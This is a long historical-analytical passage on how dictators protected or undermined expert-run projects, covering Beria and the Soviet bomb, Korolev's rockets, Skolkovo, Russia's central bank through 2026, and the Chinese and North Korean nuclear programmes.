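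In *Secrecy and the Soviet State* (2023), Harrison calls this a trade-off, in which Soviet leaders gave up some of the state's ability to get things done in return for a firmer hold on power. The atomic project does not fit this account easily, because it was both very secret and very effective. One explanation is that Stalin made up for the inefficiency its secrecy caused by giving it people and materials from the rest of the economy. Another is that much of its secrecy served a military purpose that any government would have recognised, and the American project was very secret too.

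### Whether terror helped

Khariton thought that Beria "personified evil" in his country's modern history and was also "a first class manager", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lavrentiy P. Beria*. If Khariton was right on both counts, it is hard to know how much of the project's success came from fear and how much from competent administration.

According to a popular story among Soviet physicists, Beria drew up a list of punishments in case the 1949 test failed, then used the same list to hand out medals, so that those he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position. In his view, Beria protected them, including the Jewish scientists, as long as they were useful. Kapitsa had argued at the time that distrust was the main obstacle, because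 scientists who lacked respect and authority would not serve with enthusiasm. Kozhevnikov pays more attention to bargaining and presents Kapitsa as a skilful lobbyist who overestimated his own influence.

The argument that terror helped the project is strongest outside the laboratories. Forced labour let the project build whole cities quickly in places where few people would have chosen to live. Other officials feared Beria, which probably made them answer him faster, but Pervukhin still obstructed the heavy water plant.

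There is less reason to think that fear made the physicists work better. The Americans had built a bomb in about three years without threatening their scientists with death, and they had no design to copy. The comparison is imperfect, since they also had plenty of uranium and an undamaged economy. Kurchatov missed his first deadline by two years and kept his job, so Beria seems to have understood that punishing the few people who could do the work would only delay it further. Fear may also have made the scientists cautious, since a physicist who might be killed for failing had good reason to prefer a proven American design to a better but untested one.

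### The fall of Beria

Stalin died in March 1953, and Beria became deputy prime minister and head of a reunited interior ministry. As the theory of dangerous subordinates would predict, other Soviet leaders feared him much more than they feared any physicist, since he controlled the secret police and might use it to seize power. They arrested him in June and accused him of conspiring with the American "imperialists", and he was shot on 23 December.

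Beria's colleagues also reportedly accused him of preparing the first hydrogen bomb test without telling them. The charge is weak evidence, because they had just arrested him and needed reasons, but it is at least plausible. The 1945 decree had left Stalin as the only person with authority over Beria in atomic matters, and after Stalin died, Beria might well have continued to keep the project secret from everyone else.

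The project hardly suffered from Beria's arrest. Stalin's successors disagreed about a great deal, but they all wanted nuclear weapons and knew who could make them. On 12 August 1953, less than seven weeks after the arrest, the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb. Kurchatov ran his institute until his death in 1960, and Khariton remained scientific director of the weapons laboratory until 1992.

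## Soviet rockets, Skolkovo and Russia's central bank

The atomic project outlived Beria because every Soviet leader wanted the bomb. The space programme had less support and depended heavily on Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin. It began to lose its privileges soon after his colleagues removed him in 1964. In post-Soviet Russia, the Skolkovo technology centre near Moscow declined even faster, but the central bank has stayed professional under the same governor since 2013.

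### Korolev's arrest and the prison laboratories

Sergei Korolev, who later ran the rocket programme, started out among army-sponsored engineers. In 1937 Stalin began purging the officer corps, and his police shot Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the most important supporter of rocket research. The engineers then came under suspicion too. Police arrested Korolev on 27 June 1938, and he received a ten-year sentence (NASA, 2013). Valentin Glushko, a colleague who designed engines, seems to have stayed out of the camps by denouncing him, although the order of events is uncertain. According to HistoryNet, interrogators broke Korolev's jaw and tortured him until he confessed, and the authorities shot his institute's director and deputy director. Korolev mined gold in Siberia for 12 hours a day and lost all his teeth to scurvy.

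Soon after Germany invaded Poland, a new trial cut his sentence to eight years, and the police moved him to a sharashka, or prison laboratory, in Moscow. He worked there under Andrei Tupolev, an aircraft designer who was also a prisoner. The secret police, who ran these laboratories, picked prisoners with useful skills, fed them better than the camps did and set them military tasks. They could free prisoners whose designs succeeded and send those who were no use back to a camp.

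According to Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, the Bolsheviks distrusted engineers who had trained before the revolution but could not yet replace them, so they accused these engineers of sabotage and made them work as prisoners. Imprisonment was an extreme way around the trade-off between loyalty and competence, since a prisoner can hardly defect to a rival. This distrust does not explain Korolev's arrest, though, because he was ten at the time of the revolution and had trained under the Soviets.

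Tupolev and his fellow prisoners designed the Tu-2, a successful wartime bomber, so a sharashka could produce good engineering. But Tupolev had been a leading designer before his arrest, and he might have done the work sooner as a free man. V. G.'s *Sputnik V* calls the sharashkas forerunners of the space programme. This is partly true, because Korolev joined a prison group in Kazan, led by Glushko, that built small rocket engines to boost aircraft. Meanwhile German engineers developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and Korolev had to start by copying it when he was freed in 1944 after six years.

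### A direct line to Khrushchev

Until the mid-1950s, missile designers ranked well below the physicists who had built the bomb. Korolev told his engineers to humour the atomic scientists at first, but eventually to prove to them that they were only passengers. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, dates the change in the designers' standing to 20 February 1956, when one of Korolev's missiles carried a live nuclear warhead about 1,190 kilometres.

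A week later Khrushchev and several other leaders visited Korolev's design bureau. Khrushchev recalled that they walked around the rocket like peasants at a market, poking it to test its strength, but came away confident in Korolev. According to Khrushchev's son Sergei, Korolev could telephone Khrushchev directly from then on. This gave him an informal way around ministries that might have delayed his requests, as Stalin's 1945 decree had formally given Beria.

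Korolev wanted to explore space, and the army wanted missiles. The rocket he designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States also put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957. That December Khrushchev gave country houses to the programme's six chief designers. Korolev received a doctorate without writing a dissertation, and in 1958 thirteen rocket designers entered the Academy of Sciences, where many physicists regarded them as intruders.

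Gel'man (2022) argues in *The Politics of Bad Governance in Contemporary Russia* that Korolev's skill at persuading Khrushchev mattered at least as much as his skill as an organiser. Khrushchev needed successes to establish himself at home and abroad, so he paid for human space flight despite fierce resistance from the military. In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space.

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and Korolev died in January 1966. Under pressure from the arms industry, the new leaders gave military projects priority over human space flight. Cosmonauts died in accidents in 1967 and 1971. Gel'man writes that the Soviet Union had in effect left the race to the Moon well before the Americans landed there in July 1969.

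Siddiqi's history of the N-1, the rocket meant to take cosmonauts to the Moon, complicates this account. The state spent 4.5 billion roubles on the project, which ended after a series of explosions in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Funding therefore continued for several years after the project lost both its patron and its chief designer. Some of its problems began while both men were in place. Korolev and Glushko almost came to blows over which propellants to use, then stopped speaking, and Korolev went ahead without the country's leading engine designer. Siddiqi also mentions managerial gridlock, technical limits and shortages. The government kept the project secret until 1989, so few Soviet citizens knew it had failed.

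Space flight also lost priority in the democratic United States, where NASA's budget peaked in 1966 and the last Moon landing took place in 1972. The Soviet programme lost its lead and its priority with the ruler, but it kept much of its competence. Descendants of Korolev's rocket and spacecraft were still flying half a century later, and from 2011 to 2020 they were the only means of carrying people to the International Space Station.

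### Skolkovo and the five stages

Gel'man sees the same pattern in many Russian success stories. A ruler adopts a project, it produces a quick result, little of its success spreads, the ruler's priorities change, and the project loses its special standing. Skolkovo went through these stages in a few years. Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, made it the symbol of his plan to modernise Russian technology.

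| Stage | Space programme | Skolkovo |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler makes the project a priority and protects its managers | Khrushchev backed Korolev against the military | Medvedev gave it state money, and large companies made donations |
| Concentrated resources bring a quick, visible result | Sputnik in 1957 and Gagarin's flight in 1961 | A much-publicised centre with foreign partners, including Intel and MIT |
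| Little of the success spreads | The rest of the economy became less efficient | The project covered one suburban area |
| Priorities change | Khrushchev fell in 1964 and Korolev died in 1966 | Medvedev left the presidency in 2012 |
| The project loses its standing | Military work came first, and the Moon programme failed | Funding fell, and a criminal investigation began in 2013 |

The donations stopped because the authorities no longer required them. Investigators accused Skolkovo's senior managers of misusing funds, and the Kremlin turned to a technology district at Moscow State University. Its partner there was a foundation led by Katerina Tikhonova, whom the media have identified as Vladimir Putin's daughter.

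The decline may have had causes other than Medvedev's departure. Russia's relations with the West deteriorated soon afterwards, the rouble lost much of its value and the economy stagnated, all of which would have hurt a centre that relied on foreign companies. It is also doubtful whether Skolkovo was ever a success in the way Sputnik was. Gel'man says he is writing about real achievements rather than fake showcases, but the results he reports for Skolkovo are mainly publicity.

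### Success as part of bad governance

Gel'man's term "bad governance" describes a state with weak courts and widespread corruption, in which officials mainly use their posts to enrich themselves. He argues that successful projects are a regular product of bad governance rather than exceptions to it, because a ruler who governs badly has a particular need for something to be proud of.

This need affects which projects a ruler chooses. In the early 2000s Putin strongly supported a tax reform that soon brought in money. A pension reform from the same period, which would have brought benefits only decades later, ended in a compromise that solved little. Like the tax reform, a rocket launch or a new technology centre is attractive because the ruler can expect to benefit while still in office.

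Concentrating money and specialists on a favoured project also leaves less for everything else. In the 1960s, when Soviet computing was close to the world's best, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for managing the economy. His supporters were middle-ranking officials, and he had no direct access to a leader like Khrushchev. The top leaders were indifferent, the finance minister opposed him, and the government never built the network. Glushkov may, however, have been too optimistic about what computers could do for a planned economy.

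Managers elsewhere have little reason to copy a successful project. Gel'man describes a Russian state in which inspectors constantly monitor every organisation and punish small breaches of contradictory rules. Trying something new is dangerous without a powerful patron to keep the inspectors away, and few managers have one. He also cites Ora John Reuter and Graeme Robertson, who found that Russian governors lose their jobs more often for failing to deliver votes than for poor economic results.

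Patronage doesn't guarantee good work either. Putin's ally German Gref greatly improved Sberbank, the country's largest bank, while another ally, Vladimir Yakunin, used the state railways to extract money. Russia's coronavirus vaccine, Sputnik V, had the leadership's full support and was ready remarkably quickly. But, as V. G. points out, many Russians distrusted it, and the country had more than 324,000 excess deaths in 2020.

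Some successes have lasted longer. The Higher School of Economics, a university that the government founded in 1992, became a leading source of economic advice to the state. But it later got rid of several professors known for their critical views, and V. G. judges that a programme to extend its experience to other universities had only modest results. Gel'man (2018), in *Exceptions and Rules*, also counts the region of Tatarstan as a success. A local elite kept control of major companies there and managed a smooth change of leader in 2010. By early 2017 the region's Alabuga zone accounted for 64 per cent of the earnings of Russia's 24 special economic zones. That year Moscow refused to extend the treaty that set out Tatarstan's powers, and Gel'man expected the region's autonomy to shrink further.

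Gel'man's thesis is hard to disprove, because a project that fades fits his five stages and he can say that one that endures helps to keep a bad system going. Thandika Mkandawire made a similar complaint about theories of African government that treat every success as an enclave. The central bank is a useful test because it has avoided the last two stages for more than a decade.

### What the central bank did in 2014 and 2022

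Elvira Nabiullina, a former economic development minister, became governor of the Central Bank of Russia in June 2013. The bank's main instrument is its key rate, which determines what commercial banks pay to borrow from it. Raising the rate makes loans more expensive and saving in roubles more attractive, which slows inflation but also holds back business.

In the second half of 2014 oil prices roughly halved, while Western sanctions over the annexation of Crimea cut Russian companies off from foreign loans. In November the bank stopped spending its reserves to hold the rouble at a chosen level. On the night of 15 December it raised the key rate from 10.5 to 17 per cent. The rouble fell further the next day before steadying. High rates made the 2015 recession more painful, but by the end of 2017 inflation was below the bank's 4 per cent target.

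After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. The bank raised its key rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent on 28 February. The authorities also limited withdrawals and transfers of foreign currency and made exporters sell most of their foreign earnings for roubles. The panic at the banks subsided, the rouble returned to its pre-war value in the spring, and by July the key rate was lower than before the invasion. The bank deserves only part of the credit, because energy exports were bringing in a great deal of money while imports had collapsed.

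Russia's central bank had left about half its reserves where foreign governments could freeze them. Either nobody told the bank about the invasion of Ukraine in time, or nobody expected such a severe response. In both cases, Putin got little benefit from the bank's expertise when he made his most important decision, which was to invade.

### Why Putin kept it professional

Gel'man argues that political leaders cannot manage taxes and banking without qualified people, and that even a corrupt government wants to avoid a financial crisis. Putin became prime minister in 1999, a year after Russia defaulted on its debts, so he had seen what such a crisis could do.

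Experts are useful to the ruler in other ways. They reassure businesses that greedy officials will not seize their property, they give him another group to play off against his allies, and they can take the blame for unpopular measures. Running monetary policy also takes only a few experts, as in the African cases.

But a technocrat without a following is not necessarily safe. Alexei Ulyukaev, the economic development minister, objected to how the government planned to sell shares in the state oil company Rosneft, whose head, Igor Sechin, is close to Putin. Putin dismissed Ulyukaev in November 2016, and a court later sentenced him to eight years in prison for bribery. Gel'man, relying on media reports, thinks he was probably innocent. Like Nabiullina, Ulyukaev was in no position to stage a coup, but dismissing him, unlike dismissing her, did not risk a run on the banks.

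### The bank's position in 2026

War spending has made the bank's work harder. The bank raised its key rate to a record 21 per cent in October 2024 and has since lowered it cautiously. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Warns of Higher Inflation as It Lowers Key Rate* (2026), the cut from 14.25 to 14 per cent in July 2026 came amid fears that Ukrainian attacks on oil refineries would push prices up again. The bank controls neither the attacks nor the budget. Nabiullina has publicly discussed how state spending affects the key rate, as reported in Независимая газета's *Набиуллина объяснила, как на ключевую ставку давит бюджет* (2026).

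In June she missed the annual economic forum in St Petersburg because of illness, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Chief Skips SPIEF After Calling In Sick* (2026) reported. Rumours soon followed, and Money.pl's *"Trzeba kogoś dać ludowi na rozstrzelanie". Szefowa rosyjskiego banku w niełasce?* (2026) raised the possibility that she had angered the Kremlin by wanting lower defence spending. The better evidence points to an ordinary illness. According to 15min's *Įvardijo Rusijos centrinio banko vadovės ligą ir kas ją gali pakeisti*, three people told the Financial Times that she had a respiratory infection, and she was answering journalists' questions again by 20 June. Still, the speculation suggests that people did not believe the law alone protected the bank.

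Criticism returned in the autumn, when commentators in Блокнот's *«Набиуллина продолжит лечить инфляцию удушением экономики»* (2026) accused Nabiullina of treating inflation by strangling the economy. She told parliament that autumn that she would not hurry to cut rates, because inflation was the greatest threat and would hurt the poorest most. According to Novinky's *Ukrajinské údery nám dělají velké problémy, přiznala šéfka ruské centrální banky* (2026), she also admitted that Ukrainian strikes on industry were causing serious problems.

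She also has powerful supporters. Her third term ends in June 2027, and the law does not allow a fourth (Вечерняя Казань, *Набиуллина ответила на вопрос о новом сроке на посту главы ЦБ*, 2026). Andrei Kostin, head of the state bank VTB, has proposed appointing her "for life". On 7 December the Kremlin declined to comment on an extension, though its spokesman said decision-makers always consider the views of business (Мамров, *Песков напомнил об установленных сроках полномочий Набиуллиной*, 2026). The finance minister, Anton Siluanov, is open to a fourth term (Антонова, *Силуанов допустил переназначение Набиуллиной на пост главы ЦБ РФ на четвертый срок*, 2026).

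### Why it has outlasted the showcases

A patron needs a showcase project less once he has celebrated it, but a bank run or runaway inflation is always a danger. Putin therefore has a reason to protect the central bank even in years when it has no achievements he can publicize.

Putin can also tell fairly quickly whether the central bank is failing. The exchange rate changes every day and food prices every week, so he does not have to trust economists the way Beria had to trust physicists. Nabiullina may understand better than most people how weak the economy is, and in Egorov and Sonin's model such knowledge makes a subordinate dangerous. But she commands no troops, so she would have little to offer a plotter until after a coup had succeeded.

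The central bank fits only part of Gel'man's thesis. As he would predict, its methods have not spread to the rest of the state. But it uses few resources that other agencies need, and Putin seems to value it more for preventing crises than for any prestige.

The central bank's survival so far has also been easier than it looks. Putin has dominated Russian politics throughout Nabiullina's time as governor, so the bank has not lost its patron, a loss that damaged both the space programme and Skolkovo. But a central bank can decline even under the same president, as Uganda's did once Yoweri Museveni needed money for an election. Putin has been able to pay for his war mainly through the budget, leaving interest rates to the bank. He might be less patient if high rates threatened the supply of weapons.

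### Whether competence prolongs the war

The central bank makes it easier for Putin to continue the war by keeping prices and banks fairly stable, even if some of its staff dislike the war. Gel'man argued more generally, before the invasion, that technocrats who merely keep the economy running help to legitimise the system they work for, and that its leaders gain more from this than the technocrats do.

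In the bank's defence, inflation hurts everyone in Russia, including people who oppose the war, and a financial collapse might not have ended it. Putin might have cut pensions before he cut the army. A governor who stays may also be able to argue for less military spending, although if Nabiullina has done so, it has not stopped the war.

Elvira Nabiullina's resignation would make little difference to the war or to Russian households if Putin could easily find someone as able to run the central bank. If he could not, her staying matters a great deal to both. She cannot protect people's savings without also protecting the government's finances.

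## Nuclear weapons programmes in China and North Korea

For about ten years, Mao Zedong, who led China from 1949 to 1976, protected the scientists building his nuclear weapons. In 1966 he began the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within his own party and society, and it reached the scientists' laboratories. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a full-power hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the campaign. The programme shows how far a ruler can protect a project from a campaign he started himself. North Korea's programme is even harder to reconcile with the view that personal rule ruins complex projects, because the country is poor and isolated, and one family has ruled it since 1948.

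### The Chinese project's patrons

Mao decided to build a nuclear bomb at a meeting on 15 January 1955, where scientists showed the party's leaders samples of Chinese uranium. The United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons in 1953 and 1954, according to Zuoyue Wang (2010) in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines from July 1958 that put the bomb ahead of every other project for rebuilding the country.

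Marshal Nie Rongzhen, a vice-premier, ran the programme from day to day. He was in charge of science for both the party and the government, and from 1958 he chaired the commission that oversaw military research. His patron was Zhou Enlai, the premier. In November 1962 the leadership set up a fifteen-member special commission to speed up the first bomb. It consisted of Zhou, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers (Hui Zhang, 2024, *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*). Stalin had given similar powers to a committee under his former police chief, but Zhou's commission put much of the government in charge.

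Official priority did not always bring funding. In 1958 the Chinese Academy of Sciences was granted a budget of 200 million yuan for satellite work, but the money did not arrive until Gu Yu, an administrator married to one of Mao's political secretaries, used her connections. Two years later she got the academy included among the four agencies with first claim on scarce materials.

The top leaders also followed the first test closely. When bad weather threatened to disrupt it, Zhou approved a delay and sent the new plan to eight colleagues, including Mao and Nie, according to ThePrint. By the end of 1968, Mao had purged five of the eight.

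### Scientists with foreign degrees

Mao considered Western-trained scientists bourgeois and thought the party should use them without fully trusting them, but the bomb project needed them. Wang Ganchang had earned his doctorate in Germany under Lise Meitner, and Qian Sanqiang had worked in Paris with Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical design of the first bomb, had a doctorate from Purdue University in Indiana. Qian Xuesen, the chief architect of the missile programme, came home after the American government detained him as a suspected communist.

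By one estimate, about 2,000 scientists returned to China between 1949 and 1956. Zuoyue Wang argues that nationalism drew many of them to the new government. They had lost hope in the corrupt government before it and wanted science to make the country strong. If he is right, few of them would have wanted to help China's enemies, so the state had less need to buy their loyalty than the dictator-and-vizier model suggests.

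The bomb project also gave its scientists some political protection. A campaign against "rightists" in 1957 removed 167 scientists from the academy, but the physics institute that worked on the bomb seems to have suffered less than the others. Party officials still sent scientists to do farm labour and treated senior ones as technicians. Nie told a party committee that it had to trust the experts if it wanted them to do the work. In July 1961 the party issued his "Fourteen Points", which protected scientists from political interference and guaranteed them five full working days in a six-day week. Zuoyue Wang concludes that the improvement came from the state's military needs and owed little to a softening of its ideology.

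Secrecy separated the project from the rest of China. Plant 221, the main weapons base, stood on a high grassland in Qinghai province. *The Agony of Jinyintan* (Yin, 2021), a memoir by a former police official there, describes guards at every building, separate routes to work for different units, and inspectors who secretly read the staff's letters. Most employees did not know what they were making.

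Local people suffered for this secrecy. In 1958 the police arrested more than 700 people in a county of 19,000, mostly Tibetan and Mongolian herders, for supposedly plotting a rebellion. Most of those arrested belonged to wolf-hunting teams that the county government had organised. Officials also expelled up to 9,000 herders in forced marches on which hundreds died, according to Yin's findings, reported in The Independent's *Plant 221*.

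### Famine and the loss of Soviet help

In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a model atomic bomb and its technical data. It withdrew the offer in June 1959, and its advisers left the following year. The Chinese named their first bomb 596 after the year and month of the refusal.

The Soviets had already supplied a great deal. *Selections From 'China Today: Nuclear Industry'* (1988), the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's translation of China's official history, records that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was nearly complete and had most of its equipment. The plutonium reactor had only a concrete base. Managers suspended construction of the reactor and moved their people and materials to uranium enrichment. Kurchatov had pursued plutonium and enrichment together in the Soviet Union, but China lacked the resources to do both.

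Lanzhou also needed uranium hexafluoride, the gas it would enrich, which the Soviets had promised to provide. Two Chinese institutes built small, improvised facilities to make it while work continued on a proper factory. Lanzhou produced its first bomb-grade uranium in January 1964, nine months before the test. The Publishers Weekly review of *China Builds the Bomb*, a history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, fairly credits the Soviets with a critical role at the beginning and the Chinese with most of the work.

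The project had meanwhile survived the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China rapidly, which caused a famine that killed at least 30 million people. Many officials wanted to stop funding the bomb. Nie argued that the weapons would deter attack and that the research would also improve conventional arms, and Mao backed him. Zuoyue Wang takes this account from Feigenbaum's *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003), a study of how the Chinese military gained such influence over the economy. Tong Zhao notes in *The Bomb is Back* (2026) that lavish spending on the programme continued while people starved. So the programme survived partly because the government did not answer to the people who were starving and could put the bomb ahead of feeding them.

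### The search for a hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is better evidence of Chinese ability than the atomic bomb, because the scientists had no working design to start from. They knew of a Soviet model that wrapped layers of fusion fuel around an atomic bomb, but this design could not produce the yield they wanted. They searched decades of foreign newspapers for clues and found only a remark that the American physicist Edward Teller had had a brilliant idea.

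In the autumn of 1965 Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to use a computer there. Their managers wanted a bigger version of the layered bomb. One day a programmer entered 20 times too much fusion fuel and got a spectacular result. The group learned from the mistake how much depended on the density of the fuel. Yu, who thought that improving the layered bomb would lead nowhere, worked out how to use the energy of a separate atomic explosion to compress the fuel before it burned.

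In December the deputy minister Liu Xiyao made Yu's design the main plan and kept the layered bomb as a backup. A reduced-power version of Yu's design worked on 28 December 1966, and on 17 June 1967 a bomber dropped a 3.3-megaton bomb. Yu later said that the Cultural Revolution would have held up the programme if Liu had hesitated.

### The Cultural Revolution inside the programme

At first Zhou and Nie protected the most urgent work. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over its own territory. Red Guards, the young radicals who answered Mao's call, were taking over trains across the country, and managers at Plant 221 begged Zhou to keep them off the train carrying the warheads. Nie obtained an order from Zhou banning wall posters, mass protests and public denunciations inside the nuclear complex. Kulacki (2015) reconstructs these events from Chinese histories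 in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, but warns that these histories draw on archives that independent scholars cannot check.

Competition with France gave the scientists their own reason to keep working. Early in 1967 they heard that France might test a hydrogen bomb that year, and "being ahead of France" became a slogan that eased quarrels within the design group.

Less urgent projects suffered more. Builders began work on a prototype reactor for nuclear submarines in September 1965. Two years later they had finished only the groundwork for its main building and none of the 14 planned laboratories. Mao sent soldiers to help in July 1968, and the reactor was ready in April 1970. The official history attributes the delay to the Cultural Revolution, which suggests that the protection given to the hydrogen bomb project did not cover the whole nuclear industry.

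The Seventh Ministry of Machine Building, which made missiles, split into two factions that both claimed to be defending Mao. Tsao-fan Yu-li's *Incident of 23 April* (1967), an article from one side, accuses the other of a bloody assault after five days of confrontation. The article is too partisan to establish who started the fight, but it leaves little doubt that employees of a top-secret ministry were fighting one another.

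In June 1968 attackers beat to death Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist with a doctorate from the University of Birmingham who ran research on rocket materials. Zhou then ordered armed guards for several hundred scientists and engineers in the advanced weapons programmes. The government had to choose which individuals to protect because working for a secret ministry no longer kept anyone safe.

By then Nie needed protection himself. Radicals accused him of trusting experts blindly and of building up his own authority at Mao's expense, the sort of charge one would expect from the theory of dangerous subordinates. In written self-criticisms, Nie told Mao that he had encouraged scientists more than he had criticised them and had put modernisation before revolution.

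The worst persecution at Plant 221 came after the hydrogen bomb. According to Tong Zhao, between 1969 and 1971 it affected roughly 80 per cent of the managers and about 90 per cent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. Wei Shijie, a retired physicist who worked there, told reporters that officials had detained about 4,000 people in the project and that about 50 were executed, were beaten to death or killed themselves. Tong Zhao finds that the main events in Wei's novel about these years match other records, although some details may be invented.

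These figures are hard to reconcile with Zuoyue Wang's judgement that nuclear weapons scientists escaped the worst of the violence. He was comparing them with the rest of the Academy of Sciences, where political repression killed 106 scientists, including Zhao Jiuzhang, who had led the satellite project. Zhou's order also covered only hundreds of people, while as many as 30,000 lived at Plant 221 at its peak. Reports from outside were confused too. The CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution* lists Qian Sanqiang and Wang Ganchang among arrested scientists and states that Wang Ganchang was charged with relying too heavily on foreign textbooks.

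The timing suggests that protection weakened once Mao had his hydrogen bomb. But 1969 was also the year of border clashes with the Soviet Union, and the plant was suspect because Soviet experts had helped to plan it, so both explanations may be true.

### Management or Mao

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that weapons projects do well when rulers respect their scientists' professional independence. In *How did China's nuclear weapons project succeed?* (2012), a chapter of his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he calls China a crucial test because a poor country succeeded so quickly that many foreign experts expected others to follow. According to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013), Hymans's explanation is that Mao wanted the bomb badly and that Nie, a gifted organiser, had the freedom to make good use of his scientists' nationalism and professionalism.

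This fits the years before 1966 well. Mao's restraint may not have been a settled policy, though, since he was interfering in almost everything else and Nie had to keep winning exemptions. Mao also shared more power in those years than he did later. When he turned on the party's other leaders, he weakened the scientists' protectors, even though he still wanted the weapons.

### The evidence from North Korea

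Liao Tianli, a writer who has interviewed veterans of Plant 221, told The New York Times that China's position then was a bit like North Korea's now. But much less is known about North Korea's programme, and no memoirs like the Chinese ones have appeared.

Few North Korean defectors worked on the weapons, and many describe conditions from years ago or at second hand. State media publish what Kim Jong Un, ruler since December 2011, wants people to believe, although analysts learn a good deal from the photographs. Satellite images show construction and launches but not how decisions are made. A United Nations panel tracked smuggled parts and front companies until Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. A group of eleven countries has since taken over some of this work.

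North Korean defectors describe a system that picks gifted children for special schools and sends the best to a few universities in the capital or to a defence university. Family background matters as well as marks. Many nuclear specialists live in a closed district around the Yongbyon reactor, north of Pyongyang, where the authorities restrict travel and expect people to inform on one another. Nobody can say how typical these accounts are, though they resemble what is known of Soviet closed cities.

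The rewards are easier to see because Kim advertises them. He has built streets of flats for scientists in Pyongyang, including a street that opened in 2015. Engineers receive medals and banquets, and after a successful engine test in March 2017, state media showed Kim carrying one man on his back. The living conditions of ordinary technicians at Yongbyon are unknown.

Kim Jong Un had his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, executed in 2013. Jang had his own network of officials and businesses, which could have made him a serious rival. Leading missile officials, such as Kim Jong Sik and Jang Chang Ha, have appeared beside the ruler for years, including after failures. This fits the loyalty-competence trade-off if rocket engineers are no use to plotters. But outsiders can follow only the famous ones, and newspapers would not report the disappearance of a junior engineer.

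### How Kim treats failure

Under Kim Jong Il, North Korea claimed that satellites had reached orbit when they had not. His son, Kim Jong Un, has been more open, at least about failures that foreigners could detect.

| Failure | What Kim or his officials did in public |
|---|---|
| A satellite rocket broke up in April 2012 | State media admitted it the same day, and a second attempt succeeded in December |
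| Most launches of the Musudan missile failed in 2016 | State media ignored the failures and celebrated a success in June; engineers moved to a different engine |
| A satellite launch failed in May 2023 | A party meeting harshly criticised those responsible, who tried again in August and succeeded in November |
| A satellite rocket exploded in May 2024 | Kim told weapons scientists not to lose heart, because people learn from failure |
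| A new destroyer tipped over at its launch in May 2025 | Kim called it a criminal act, and the authorities detained several officials |

Kim's reaction to the failed destroyer launch shows that his tolerance has limits. He saw the accident himself and blamed carelessness. He may find it easier to forgive a rocket failure when engineers are trying something new, and shipyard managers are probably easier to replace than rocket designers. The public record shows only that missile work continued after failures, usually under the same leaders. Outsiders do not know what happened privately.

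### What North Korea had built by 2026

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Most estimates put the yield of the first below one kiloton and that of the last well above 100. In 2017 it flew missiles with enough range to reach the American mainland, and from 2023 it tested solid-fuelled ones, which crews can launch at shorter notice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. Its long-range missiles had flown almost straight up and come down in nearby seas, so outsiders could not tell whether a warhead would survive a normal flight.

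North Korea's nuclear programme was a remarkable achievement for such a poor country, but it was slow. Its main plutonium reactor started in 1986, twenty years before the first test, although an agreement with the United States stopped plutonium production for eight of those years. China had its first bomb less than ten years after Mao decided to build one. Personal rule evidently did not prevent North Korea from succeeding, but it may have made the work slower or more expensive. No one has the figures to check.

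### Explaining both successes

Both governments had reason to fear attack by a much stronger enemy, which explains why they wanted the bomb. But fear did not make Mao treat his scientists well, and it may lead a ruler to look harder for traitors among the people he needs most. The persecution at Plant 221 became severe in 1969, just as Mao was preparing for a possible nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

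Persistence probably mattered more. China's nuclear weapons programme reportedly took over half of the country's military research budget from 1965 to 1979, and three generations of the Kim family have paid for North Korea's. Long-term support lets engineers learn from mistakes and train successors. This support is also partly a result of success, because a ruler is more likely to keep funding a project that is making progress.

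Foreign technology saved both countries years of work. North Korea received a research reactor and training from the Soviet Union, copied Soviet missiles obtained from Egypt, and bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It still depends on imported parts. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, found 290 foreign electronic components in the wreckage of one North Korean missile fired at Ukraine. China, however, developed its hydrogen bomb after foreign help had ended. Its scientists benefited from managers who let them discard one design after another and keep a backup.

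The results were also hard to fake. Kim can watch a missile fly, and foreign seismographs record every nuclear explosion. A ruler who understands no physics can therefore employ experts without relying on their word, as Beria did. Successful tests protect the experts less than one might expect. The explosion of June 1967 proved that China's hydrogen bomb worked, but interrogators asked its builders about their loyalty, which the test could not prove.

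## Nuclear weapons programmes in Iraq and Libya

Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya both had oil money, bought nuclear equipment abroad and tried for years to get a bomb, but neither succeeded. Mao and the Kims did, in much poorer countries. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2016) argues that both men had weakened their states to stay in power, and so could not run a complicated project or find out how it was going. Her book on the two programmes, *Unclear Physics*, takes its title from an Iraqi joke. According to Jeremy Bernstein in The New York Review of Books, a secretary mistyped "Nuclear Physics" on a letter, and the scientists, who were never sure what Saddam wanted from them, adopted the mistake as their motto.

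### A French reactor and two arrests

Iraq's nuclear work began as civilian research. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the late 1970s, French and Italian engineers were building a research reactor, Osirak, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad.

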